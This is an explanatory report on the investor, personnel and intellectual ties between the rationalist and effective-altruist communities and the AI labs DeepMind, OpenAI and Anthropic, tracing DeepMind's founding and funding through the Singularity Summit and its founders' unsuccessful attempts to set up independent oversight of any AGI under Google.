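# Investor and personnel ties between the rationalist community and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

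## Who are the rationalists, and what counts as a tie to an AI lab?

The rationalist community formed around two blogs, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex. Its members want to reason better, and many believe a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Effective altruism (EA) is a related movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. People from these two movements, or their donors, later founded, funded, governed or worked for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models.

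Observers disagree about how much these ties matter. Some critics say the ties sped up the race to build AI, and others see them as part of a coordinated campaign to steer the industry. Judging either claim requires care about who belongs to which group and what a tie between a person and a company can prove.

### How the groups arose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded the oldest of the organisations, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its aim was to speed up the arrival of AI, but Yudkowsky came to fear that future systems could become superintelligent and dangerous. By 2005, when the institute began operating in Silicon Valley, its staff were working on how to identify and manage that danger, a subject that most AI scientists ignored. From 2006 the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where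 researchers met investors. It did so at first together with Stanford University and with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. In December 2012 the institute sold the conference along with its own name, and a month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, which became a forum for their readers. The essays deal largely with cognitive biases and with Bayesian inference, a rule for revising a belief as evidence comes in. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 readers, a quarter had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. That same year Scott Alexander, a popular LessWrong contributor, launched Slate Star Codex, and much of the community's attention shifted to it.

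Effective altruism has different origins. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone willing to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives far away. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can. According to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026), it began with 23 people who promised to give 10% of their income to organisations fighting extreme poverty throughout their working lives. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011.

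Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell and became the largest funder of work on AI risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants also tied the two movements together. It recommended about $2.1 million for MIRI in 2019 and another $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years.

| Organisation | Founded | Main funder | Role |
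|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, later MIRI | 2000 | Brian and Sabine Atkins at first; later donors include Thiel and Open Philanthropy | Research and warnings about AI risk; ran the Singularity Summit |
| GiveWell | 2007 | Private donors | Analyses the effectiveness of charities |
| LessWrong | 2009 | Donors to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that now runs it | Forum of the rationalist community |
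| Giving What We Can | 2009 | Private donors | Administers the 10% pledge |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | 2014 | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Makes grants, including most of the large early ones on AI risk |

Surveys give a rough idea of the overlap between rationalists and effective altruists. In 2014, 31% of the effective altruists who answered one survey had first heard of the movement through LessWrong; by 2020 that share had dropped to 8.2%. In a 2016 LessWrong survey, 664 of 3,060 respondents, or 21.7%, called themselves effective altruists. People choose whether to answer such surveys, so the figures are unreliable, but they suggest two distinct groups with substantial overlap. The groups' priorities differ too. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who supports effective altruism, told AFP that its three big causes are global poverty, factory-farmed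 animals and global catastrophic risk. AI belongs under the last of these, so someone who gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities can be an effective altruist without ever thinking about AI.

### Why they cared about AGI early, and why they split

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The rationalists' worry about it starts from the observation that humans control the planet because they are smarter than other animals, not stronger. A machine smarter than humans might take that control away. Its intelligence would not give it humane goals, since a system can be very good at achieving a goal that isn't good. If people lost control of such a machine, they might not get a second chance. The argument doesn't depend on having a working system to examine, so it could win followers in 2005, when nobody had anything close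 to AGI.

Effective altruists reached the same conclusion by arithmetic. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. With eight billion people alive, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and vastly more if future generations count as well. Longtermism, the view that they do count and that protecting them should be a priority, came to dominate much of the movement's thinking as worries about AI grew. The result of such a calculation depends largely on the probability someone chooses, because nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction.

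People who accept all of this can still disagree about what to do. MIRI's position has hardened. By 2023 and 2024 its leaders had concluded that extinction is the default result of further AI development, and they now call for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

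The builders also assume that somebody will build AGI anyway. If they are right, staying out does not prevent AGI and only leaves it to less careful people. Elon Musk, who had long spoken of AI as a threat, helped create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up their own company in 2021. According to Albergotti (2025), *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, they have said that the best way to keep powerful models safe is to develop them first, with safety in mind. One of the seven founders has said that he never wanted to found a company but felt a duty to see AI developed safely, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told Búsqueda in *Dario Amodei, líder de Anthropic* that he shares that attitude.

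The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what would have happened if the careful people had stayed out. Joining a lab does little harm, and may help, if others would have built AGI at the same speed. But if a new lab attracts money and provokes rivals, joining brings the danger nearer, and people who join because they believe somebody will build AGI anyway help make that belief true. Albergotti also reports that Anthropic's critics say the company uses safety and regulation to consolidate power and raise its valuation.

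People who share the same premises, and even the same employer, can still disagree about whether that employer should carry on. In an interview covered by The Decoder, Amodei said he left OpenAI because he had lost trust in the sincerity of its leaders, not because of a technical disagreement. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Days later Amodei published a long essay arguing that the risks warranted a slowdown.

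### Six kinds of tie

This report defines a tie as a documented link of one of six kinds. This is more useful than the phrase "linked to effective altruism", which can mean anything from owning shares to having once attended a party.

1. An investment or grant is money that passes to a lab from someone who belongs to these groups or pays for them. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and EA donor who is serving 25 years for fraud, was an early investor in Anthropic.
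2. A board seat is a vote on the body that governs a lab, or a right to choose who gets such a vote. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, can elect part of its board.
3. Employment is a job at a lab, usually for someone who worked in one of the movements' organisations before. A spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2025) that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic's technical staff in January of that year.
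4. A family or household tie is a marriage, a kinship or a shared home. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and was once her brother Dario's roommate.
5. An introduction is a case where one person puts two others in touch and money, a job or a company follows.
6. Stated intellectual influence is a person's own account of which writer, book or argument moved them to work on AI.

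These ties carry different amounts of power. A board member can vote to dismiss a chief executive. A shareholder may or may not have a vote that matters, and a spouse or old friend has access to a decision-maker but no formal say. Influence through ideas may shape more than all of the others, but it is the hardest to trace. One person can also have several ties. Karnofsky, for example, has both an employment tie and a family tie to the same company, so counting ties makes the network look bigger than counting people does.

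The definition also excludes some connections between people involved with the labs. According to AFP's explainer, MacAskill reportedly brokered contacts between Bankman-Fried, an investor in Anthropic, and Musk, a founder of OpenAI. Those contacts count as a tie to a lab only if they led to something at one.

### Which evidence to trust

Filings, grant pages and first-hand statements are the best evidence for a tie. A company that misstates its ownership in a securities filing risks legal trouble, so it has good reason to report the numbers accurately. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* draws on the S-1, the disclosure that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Tom Brown held about 244 million shares and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, about 240.6 million. Five of the seven founders held more than Amodei. Grant pages are nearly as good as filings, because the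 grantmaker publishes the recipient, the amount and usually the purpose, but neither source can establish what anyone believed.

People's own words are almost the only evidence of their beliefs, and they need to be interpreted carefully. Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic founder, has described sharing a car with Amodei when both were doctoral students and spending the ride discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that he told the story at an event in April 2025, long after the ride, and included a joke. The story is good evidence that the two men talked about such things when they were young, but weak evidence for why they founded a company.

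Biographies and magazine profiles come next. Their writers often reconstruct private meetings from interviews, sometimes with only one side, and a good story can become accepted as fact through retelling. News reports rank at the same level unless they rest on a document or a named spokesperson, as Fortune's report on Karnofsky does. Attendance lists and inference rank lowest. A name on the programme of a Singularity Summit proves that someone attended, but they may have come to raise money or to argue.

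### Three cases

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is the easiest of the three to document because his ties are financial and left records. He gave money to rationalist organisations and invested in labs, including DeepMind and Anthropic. A man who fears a technology and invests in the companies developing it may get their founders to listen to him, but he also helps those companies grow. The records are consistent with both effects, and they cannot show whether a lab did anything differently because he owned part of it.

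Peter Thiel funded the Singularity Institute and invested in DeepMind, so he meets the definition of a tie. But he was a patron of the rationalists rather than a member, and counting him as a member would attribute to the community the motives of an investor with much wider interests. It is also easy to infer too much from his funding. Christopher Olah, a third Anthropic founder, received a $100,000 Thiel Foundation fellowship at 19 for independent research on machine learning. Thiel therefore connects the Singularity Institute to Anthropic, but the fellowship is not evidence that rationalist ideas reached Anthropic through him.

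Dario Amodei is the hardest case because he says he is not part of effective altruism, according to AFP. But he signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2010, while still a student, and Infobae reports that he publicly explained how he had directed a $10,000 donation to VillageReach, a charity that works on access to vaccines. His former roommate co-founded GiveWell, married his sister and now works at his company.

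Until 2014, the Giving What We Can pledge committed its signatories to fighting poverty in developing countries. That year the organisation widened the wording to improving the lives of others, which let members count gifts towards reducing catastrophic risks. Amodei's signature is therefore good evidence that he cared about global poverty in 2010, but is not evidence of his views on AI. He credits his interest in AI to a book from outside both movements, *The Singularity Is Near*, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. It inspired him around 2005, four years before LessWrong existed, though he finds some of its ideas crazy.

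Amodei's denial does not settle whether he is an effective altruist. Since Bankman-Fried's fraud, and with many in the Trump administration hostile to the movement, an executive has good reason to avoid the label, and an opponent has good reason to apply it to him. Membership is also vague. Neither effective altruism nor rationalism has an agreed border, and many people on the edges call themselves "EA-adjacent" or "rationalist-adjacent", which commits them to very little. There is probably no answer to whether Amodei "really is" an effective altruist. Whatever he calls himself, it is possible to establish whether he signed a pledge, whom he lived with and whom his company hired. He has documented ties to effective altruists and says he is not one.

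## How did DeepMind find its founders and first investors?

DeepMind is the oldest of the three labs. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to build AGI, an aim that confused most of the investors who heard it. Legg already had ties to the Singularity Institute and the people around it. Hassabis and Suleyman instead came to the company through chess, video games, neuroscience and a friendship from their schooldays. Peter Thiel, whom the founders reached through the Singularity Summit, made the first large investment in the company.

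### Shane Legg's path to London

Legg is a New Zealander who trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American companies that specialised in AI. He went back to university in 2003, and in June 2008 he defended a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence at USI, a university in Lugano, Switzerland. The university's notice of the defence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), names Marcus Hutter as his supervisor. The thesis was about AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of the best possible artificial agent.

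To predict what will happen next, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could check every program, so AIXI serves as a standard to measure machines against, although researchers have built rough approximations. Legg's thesis also proposed a formal definition of intelligence, which is roughly how much reward an agent earns across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

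That definition won Legg a prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to TEDAI's *Shane Legg*, a conference biography. A listing that estropico (2009) posted for one of Legg's talks gives the amount as $10,000. The Canadian institute shared a name with Yudkowsky's, but that doesn't show how closely the two worked together. Because Legg won the prize after finishing his thesis, it is good evidence that people around the Singularity Institute had noticed his work by 2008, but no evidence that they had directed it. In the same period he also won a research grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation, which had no particular interest in the Singularity.

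After a year at the Swiss Finance Institute, Legg moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London (UCL). He was there by October 2009, when he gave the talk in estropico's listing. According to the outline, he would cover Solomonoff induction, the prediction half of AIXI, and then ask whether the brain could teach AI builders anything useful and whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. Hassabis, also at UCL, was working on the first question by studying the brain in order to build AI, and the Singularity Institute had been worrying about the second for years.

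Legg's clearest contact with LessWrong came later, in 2011, when Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the site, emailed researchers a list of questions about AI risk and posted their replies. Legg gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

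Kruel also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they tried to create AGI. Legg, who had just started a company to build AGI, saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody could make a thing safe without knowing what it was or how it would work. He expected abstract analysis to remain shaky until somebody had a concrete understanding of AGI. He also thought that wider awareness of the danger could backfire. By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, he wrote, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

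The interview is strong evidence of what Legg believed in 2011, since the words are his own, but it can't explain how DeepMind began, because the company already existed. His ambition to build AGI also predates LessWrong, which opened eight months after he defended his thesis. The Singularity Institute is older than LessWrong, so its ideas could have reached him while he was working for the American companies or writing in Lugano. But he was already a specialist in superintelligent machines by the time of his first recorded tie to the institute.

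### Hassabis and Suleyman came by other routes

Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 profile for the magazine 1843, traces Hassabis's interest in AI to games. He took up chess at four, taught himself to code at eight and by 13 was the second-best chess player in the world for his age. Watching himself improve, he wondered whether a computer could learn from experience in the same way. In the summer of 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute three years later.

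Charles Matthews, who ran a Go tournament that Hassabis won at Cambridge, told Hodson that Hassabis had decided at 20 that certain things had to be in place before he could go into AI at the level he wanted. Hassabis ran a games studio, Elixir, from 1998 until he shut it in 2005. Matthews believes he did this simply to learn how to manage a company. Hassabis then started a doctorate in neuroscience at UCL, where he published influential research on memory and imagination.

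Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026) places Hassabis outside the Singularity crowd but says he shared one of its assumptions, that a single project would have the best chance of making AI safe. Hassabis imagined a group of elite scientists working together at a secluded research centre. His models were the Manhattan Project and *Ender's Game*, a novel about a child prodigy who leads a team of young strategists to save the world. He could easily have arrived at the idea without reading Yudkowsky, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence in either direction.

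Suleyman had been a friend since Hassabis was at school. Hodson reports that Hassabis told Suleyman then that the world needed grand simulations to solve its toughest social problems. Suleyman later did practical work at the company, leading its health division, whose first product warned doctors when a patient's condition worsened. *Book Review*, an essay on Mallaby's biography, says he never believed in talk of a superintelligence that would change life on Earth. He did not come to DeepMind through the rationalist community.

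Hassabis met Legg, a fellow researcher who shared his unfashionable interest, when both happened to be at UCL. Their meeting connected DeepMind to the Singularity Institute. *Book Review* describes Legg as Hassabis's link to a scene that included Yudkowsky, Hutter and Kurzweil.

### How the founders reached Peter Thiel

DeepMind's founders went to San Francisco to raise money. Mallaby, speaking at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, described how poor the prospects were in London. When Hassabis was trying to fund his games studio, Elixir, in the late 1990s, a self-described venture capitalist took him to lunch, plied him with alcohol and offered him a job as a currency trader. DeepMind was a much stranger proposition, since it planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis recalled in a conversation at Stanford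 that people were "quite confused" by the pitch (McDowell, 2026).

Thiel was a better prospect than most. He was rich, he had been a strong chess player and he funded a conference about superintelligent machines. He also wanted them built. Hodson reports that in a talk at the 2009 Summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the point at which machines rapidly improve themselves far beyond human intelligence, would take too long to come. This worried him more than a robot uprising because he thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. The Singularity Institute, which he funded, wanted people to worry that AGI would arrive before anybody could control it, so a company that promised to build AGI suited Thiel better than it suited the institute.

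Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit, and in August 2010 he spoke there about a neuroscience approach to AGI. He argued that researchers had gone wrong both by trying to write out every rule of thought by hand and by trying to copy the brain's physical networks. He proposed borrowing the brain's general methods instead. For example, the brain appears to replay experiences during sleep and draw general principles from them, and a machine could learn in a similar way. His opening slide showed the word DeepMind under a blue swirl, which was the first public reference to the company. Hodson calls the lecture an alibi, since Hassabis really needed one minute with Thiel.

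Legg spoke at the same conference, where he presented an "Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient", a test that automatically measures something like intelligence. *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blog post from that month, calls his talk the most interesting of the Summit. Two of DeepMind's three founders were therefore on the programme, and Legg was already known to the organisers' circle.

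His contacts then became useful. In *Book Review*'s telling, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel.

When Hassabis met Thiel, he talked about chess before he talked about the company. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) recounts the conversation, drawing on reporting by Cade Metz and his colleagues at The New York Times. Chess players treat a bishop and a knight as equal in value, though the two pieces move differently. Hassabis told Thiel that the best players understood the strengths of each. He knew Thiel loved chess and had planned the remark to open the conversation. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told the Times.

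Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day. Mallaby places this meeting at Thiel's house, where Hassabis pitched DeepMind. Thiel's main objection was to basing the company in London. In a 2017 talk, Hassabis said that Thiel had never invested outside the United States, perhaps not even outside the West Coast, and thought that nobody could create a successful big technology company outside Silicon Valley. He also said that Thiel decided to invest within the first meeting, and that the founders "eventually" persuaded him about London. Thiel may therefore have decided to invest quickly but taken longer to agree to the terms.

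Thiel went on to invest about $2.25 million. When he heard the pitch, DeepMind was little more than three men with a plan. Hassabis officially founded the company on 15 November 2010, three months after the Summit.

### Where the accounts disagree

Accounts differ on where the chess conversation took place. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis met Thiel at the Summit and brought up the bishop and the knight there. The Times, followed by Business Insider, places the conversation at a party at Thiel's home. Both accounts could be right if Thiel gave the party for people attending the Summit, which would also explain how Hassabis, then little known, got in.

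Yudkowsky's reported introduction matters more, because an introduction that leads to investment is itself a tie. The claim that he made it comes from *Book Review*'s summary of the biography. When Mallaby told the story aloud, he left out Yudkowsky and Legg and said only that Hassabis met Thiel at the conference. But people shortening a story usually leave out intermediaries, so the omission is only slight evidence against the introduction.

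It is also unclear how much the introduction helped. Hassabis was already speaking at an event that Thiel funded and had spent a year preparing to meet him, so he might have managed to talk to Thiel without it. The claim that the Singularity Institute's conference gave DeepMind access to its first major investor is better supported than the claim that Yudkowsky personally got the company funded, which goes beyond the evidence.

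Mallaby gives the sum as two million dollars, the Times as about $2.25 million, and Hodson as £1.4 million out of a total of £2 million. Hodson's figure matches the Times's, since £1.4 million is about $2.25 million at $1.61 to the pound, which is close to the exchange rate of the time. Mallaby was probably rounding.

His other figure is harder to reconcile. He said that Thiel's money bought 50% of the company, which would value DeepMind at about $4.5 million. Hodson reports that Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000% return when Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014. A 5,000% return on $2.25 million is about $115 million, or 19% of the price. Later investment could have diluted Thiel's share from a half to a fifth, but that is a lot of dilution in just over three years. Perhaps the whole first round bought half the company, which would put Thiel's stake in DeepMind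 at about 35% and require less dilution.

The sources are also less independent than they appear. Mallaby had over thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to his publisher, Penguin Random House, and the Times quotes Hassabis on the chess remark. The story of the bishop and the knight therefore comes largely from Hassabis, who looks good in it. Hodson is a better check, because Hassabis refused to speak to him and he relied on 25 other people, most of them anonymous. He confirms the year of preparation, the purpose of the trip and the size of Thiel's investment.

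### The investors one by one

DeepMind raised money in at least three rounds before Google bought it. The figures below come from journalists and one of the investors, not from the reports of new shares that British companies must file with Companies House, the public register.

| Investor | Round | Size | Route to DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel, with Founders Fund | First | About $2.25 million (£1.4 million) | Met the founders through the Singularity Summit |
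| Others in the first round | First | About £0.6 million in total | Unclear |
| Jaan Tallinn, through his investment fund | Second and third | About 1% of the company in the end | Donor to rationalist organisations |
| Horizons Ventures | Unclear | Unclear | Ordinary venture investor |
| Elon Musk | Unclear, but after he met Hassabis through Thiel | A small stake | Fellow recipient of Thiel's money |

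If Hodson's figures are right, Thiel supplied 70% of the first round, so most of DeepMind's starting capital came through a contact the founders made at the Singularity Institute's conference. Thiel did not share the institute's fears, and very little of the money may have come from people who did.

Accounts usually name Thiel himself as the investor, but he also had a venture firm, Founders Fund, which he set up in 2005 with Ken Howery and Luke Nosek. If the fund made the investment, most of the money probably came from outside backers, who may never have heard of the Singularity Institute.

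Thiel's support did not last. Mallaby agreed with an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations that Thiel's partners had eventually stopped investing, and said they wanted to know where the product was. Hassabis replied that this was the biggest invention in the history of humanity. Mallaby writes in his book that by late 2012 Thiel had come to think DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. AGI was an odd thing to consider too mainstream in 2012, but Thiel had liked the company in 2010 partly because hardly anybody else did. Growing popularity would have given a committed believer in the institute's cause little reason to leave.

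### Jaan Tallinn's 1%

Tallinn is the investor with the clearest tie to the rationalist community, and people often exaggerate his part in DeepMind's beginnings. When somebody wrote online that he and Thiel had funded the company, he replied that this was "moderately misleading". He had not taken part in the first round. His investment fund had joined the second and third rounds (series B and C) and had ended up with about 1% of the company. His correction deserves a good deal of trust, because he knows what he owned and was claiming less credit than he had been given.

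Tallinn's 1% share of $600 million was $6 million, which by Mallaby's figures is more than all of DeepMind was worth when Thiel invested. That was a good return, but such a small stake gave Tallinn almost no formal power.

Tallinn had made his money long before. He told Edge, a website that publishes conversations with scientists and technologists, that he and Skype's founders sold their shares when eBay bought the company in September 2005, and that he then gradually left it. He later helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, which both study and campaign on existential risk.

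By 2011 Tallinn was speaking publicly about his fear of AI. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans* (2011), a blog post by someone who heard him, describes a talk he gave that August at a conference in Copenhagen. Tallinn said he had no doubt that people would create an AI superior to humans in the near future, and he was concerned that such machines would wipe humanity out. He wished more people would think about the risk.

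Tallinn may have invested in a company trying to build the technology he warned about because he hoped to urge caution from inside. His Copenhagen talk makes this motive plausible, but in it he was explaining the danger, not his investment. He was also an experienced technology investor and may have bought shares to make a profit. The two motives are compatible, and a 1% stake is consistent with either.

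Tallinn arrived after DeepMind had its founders, its plan and its first investors. He may have influenced what they thought about safety, but he did not get the company started, so his investment is not evidence that rationalist money did.

### The investors who came for other reasons

Horizons Ventures, the venture firm of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, also backed DeepMind. It invests in many kinds of technology companies and has no evident tie to the rationalists. Its investment shows that, by the later rounds, DeepMind could attract investors without appealing to ideas about the Singularity.

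DeepMind met Musk through Thiel, who had also funded one of Musk's companies. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Musk and Hassabis compared projects. Musk said his was the most important, because a colony on Mars would let humanity survive if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow the colonists there. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too. The dialogue is suspiciously neat. If the account is broadly accurate, Hassabis directly helped persuade Musk to take AI seriously, although Yudkowsky's circle had been making the same argument for years.

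The Singularity Institute is only indirectly tied to Musk's stake in DeepMind. Hassabis met Thiel through the institute's conference, then met Musk through Thiel's portfolio. Each step is plausible and has a source, but if such ties made Musk's investment rationalist money, the term would cover most of Silicon Valley.

Musk's stake was small, but according to *Book Review*, he drew Google's attention to DeepMind by bragging about the investment to Larry Page, one of Google's founders. By then Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California, and hated it. He turned down an offer from Musk, who had no serious computing power at the time, and sold to Google after spending much of 2013 negotiating how independent DeepMind would remain.

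## What became of DeepMind's plans for outside oversight?

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014 but did not want Google alone to control any AGI they built. For about seven years they tried to give that control to a board. They got Google to promise an ethics board as part of the sale, held an oversight meeting at Elon Musk's SpaceX in 2015, and later proposed a board on which independent members would hold the deciding votes. No evidence has emerged that any of these attempts gave an outsider the power to overrule Google.

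### What the founders asked for in 2014

DeepMind could ask for a lot because both Google and Facebook wanted to buy it. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, broke the news of the ethics board and of Google's win over Facebook on 26 January. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* said the board was reportedly a condition of the deal, but its writer admitted to having no idea what that meant.

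More detail came out five years later in Hodson's profile. According to 9to5Google's summary, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Hodson learned of the contract from an anonymous person familiar with the transaction, so its exact wording remains unknown.

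The demand came from DeepMind's side. Futurism, also drawing on Hodson, credits Hassabis with putting the safeguards in place. They were consistent with the concerns Legg had described in his 2011 interview. Tallinn shared those concerns, but his stake was too small to dictate terms, and the founders had their own reasons. If the rationalists influenced the agreement, it was therefore most likely through Legg, who knew their arguments well, rather than through their money.

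Google may not have thought it was giving up much. Some of Hodson's sources doubted that DeepMind would ever create AGI, and a promise about AGI would require nothing of Google until AGI existed. If Google also got to decide whether a system counted as AGI, it could keep control of a very capable one by saying that it wasn't AGI yet.

DeepMind also kept the board secret. The Guardian asked both companies several times who sat on it, and each time DeepMind refused to say, or to confirm whether it had ever officially met. The newspaper got its only on-the-record answer in January 2016, when Hassabis was announcing that DeepMind's Go program had beaten a strong human player. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he said, adding that it was an internal board that discussed confidential matters. Because the board was secret, outsiders could not tell whether it restrained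 the company.

### The meeting at SpaceX

By then the founders had tried to involve someone from outside. In a chapter of his biography published in Colossus magazine, Mallaby describes a 2015 meeting at SpaceX about oversight. Musk must have looked like a good overseer because he had owned a small stake in DeepMind, had long called AI a threat, and was rich enough not to need Google's money.

The attempt failed once Musk backed OpenAI, which he helped create that same year. An overseer would need to know what DeepMind had built, how well it worked and what it planned to build next to judge whether it was being careful, and a competitor would want the same information. DeepMind could withhold it from Musk, which would make his oversight worthless, or share it and help a rival. Any advice from him to slow down would also have been suspect, since OpenAI would benefit from the delay.

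In 2015 few people took AGI seriously enough to spend time supervising a company that wanted to build it, and those who did were unusually likely to invest in such a company or start one. Musk was an extreme case, but Tallinn had also held shares in DeepMind and later invested in Anthropic. The small network that introduced DeepMind to its first investor included people who cared about oversight, but many of them had conflicts of interest.

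Mallaby's account is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's statement to the Guardian in January 2016 that the ethics board was progressing very well. Musk was already backing a rival lab by then. Hassabis's statement would make sense if the ethics board was a separate, internal body and the SpaceX meeting was an attempt to add outsiders. If the board was the same group that met at SpaceX, he made its progress sound much better than it was.

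In October 2017 DeepMind announced an "ethics and society" unit with a confusingly similar purpose. *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* says the unit would study the effects of new technologies on society. Researchers in such a unit can argue in a paper that a product is harmful, but that doesn't give them a vote on whether to release it.

### Project Mario

DeepMind's most ambitious plan was to change its legal structure. In his chapter, Mallaby calls the effort Project Mario and describes a proposed board of nine members, with three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company since 2015) and three who were independent.

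Suppose Alphabet wanted to license a powerful model to an army and DeepMind's three board members objected. If the board decided by simple majority, each side would start with three of the five votes it needed and would have to persuade two of the three independent members. Those three, who worked for neither side, would therefore settle a question that Alphabet would otherwise decide alone.

That balance would have been fragile. The table shows what happens if each undecided independent decides separately and is equally likely to vote either way. These assumptions are artificial, but they make the effect of a single vote easy to see.

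| Situation | Independents DeepMind needs | Chance that DeepMind wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides vote as blocs | Two of three | 50% |
| One independent always sides with Alphabet | Both of the other two | 25% |
| One DeepMind member sides with Alphabet | All three | 12.5% |
| Both of these happen | Cannot win | 0% |

The power to choose the independent members would therefore have mattered nearly as much as the number of seats. If Alphabet could have picked just one reliable ally, it would have halved DeepMind's chances. DeepMind's members also had more reason to switch sides than Alphabet's three, because Alphabet ultimately paid their salaries and could offer them promotion.

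Even if DeepMind won the vote, Alphabet might still get its way. Alphabet owned DeepMind, and English company law normally lets a majority shareholder remove directors. A sole owner can usually rewrite the company's constitution as well. A contract could restrict those powers, but to enforce it DeepMind would have to be willing to sue Alphabet, using money that came from Alphabet.

Alphabet also paid for DeepMind's computing. Training a large model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and DeepMind relied on Google for them. A board that voted against a military contract could not make Alphabet fund the next training run. Alphabet would not even need to threaten to withhold the money, since everyone involved would know that DeepMind depended on it.

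The legal structures that DeepMind proposed would have dealt with part of this problem. The options included a partial spinout and a legal form that non-profit groups use, according to Invezz (2021), which summarises a press report from that May. A spinout would reduce Alphabet's ownership, and a non-profit form could limit an owner's right to direct the organisation for its own gain. But an independent DeepMind would still have had to buy computing power from Google or get it from another rich company, which might then have made its own demands.

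Google also had an obvious financial objection. It had bought DeepMind and was still covering its losses. A partial spinout or a non-profit structure would have reduced Google's control, and perhaps its share of future profits, just when its investment might begin to pay off.

In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations had failed. An ethics board would review DeepMind's work, but Google executives would hold most of the seats. Alphabet could therefore win a contested vote without the support of any independent members, whereas it would have needed two of them on the nine-member board. Invezz reports that the founders did not believe a single corporation should be in control.

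Mallaby's version of these events probably relies heavily on Hassabis, whom he interviewed at length. The 2021 report is a useful check because it appeared five years before the biography, and it confirms that the talks took place and that DeepMind lost. The reason DeepMind lost is less certain. Google's financial objection would be enough to explain it, but the founders also had less leverage after the sale. In 2014 they could have sold to Facebook instead. Once they had sold to Google, their main threat was to resign, which would have left Google with the company and most of its staff.

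### Research with Oxford and MIRI

DeepMind was also linked through its research to people who worried about AI risk. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk, wrote the paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*. According to the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016), the paper appeared on MIRI's website and was due to be presented at an academic conference on uncertainty in AI.

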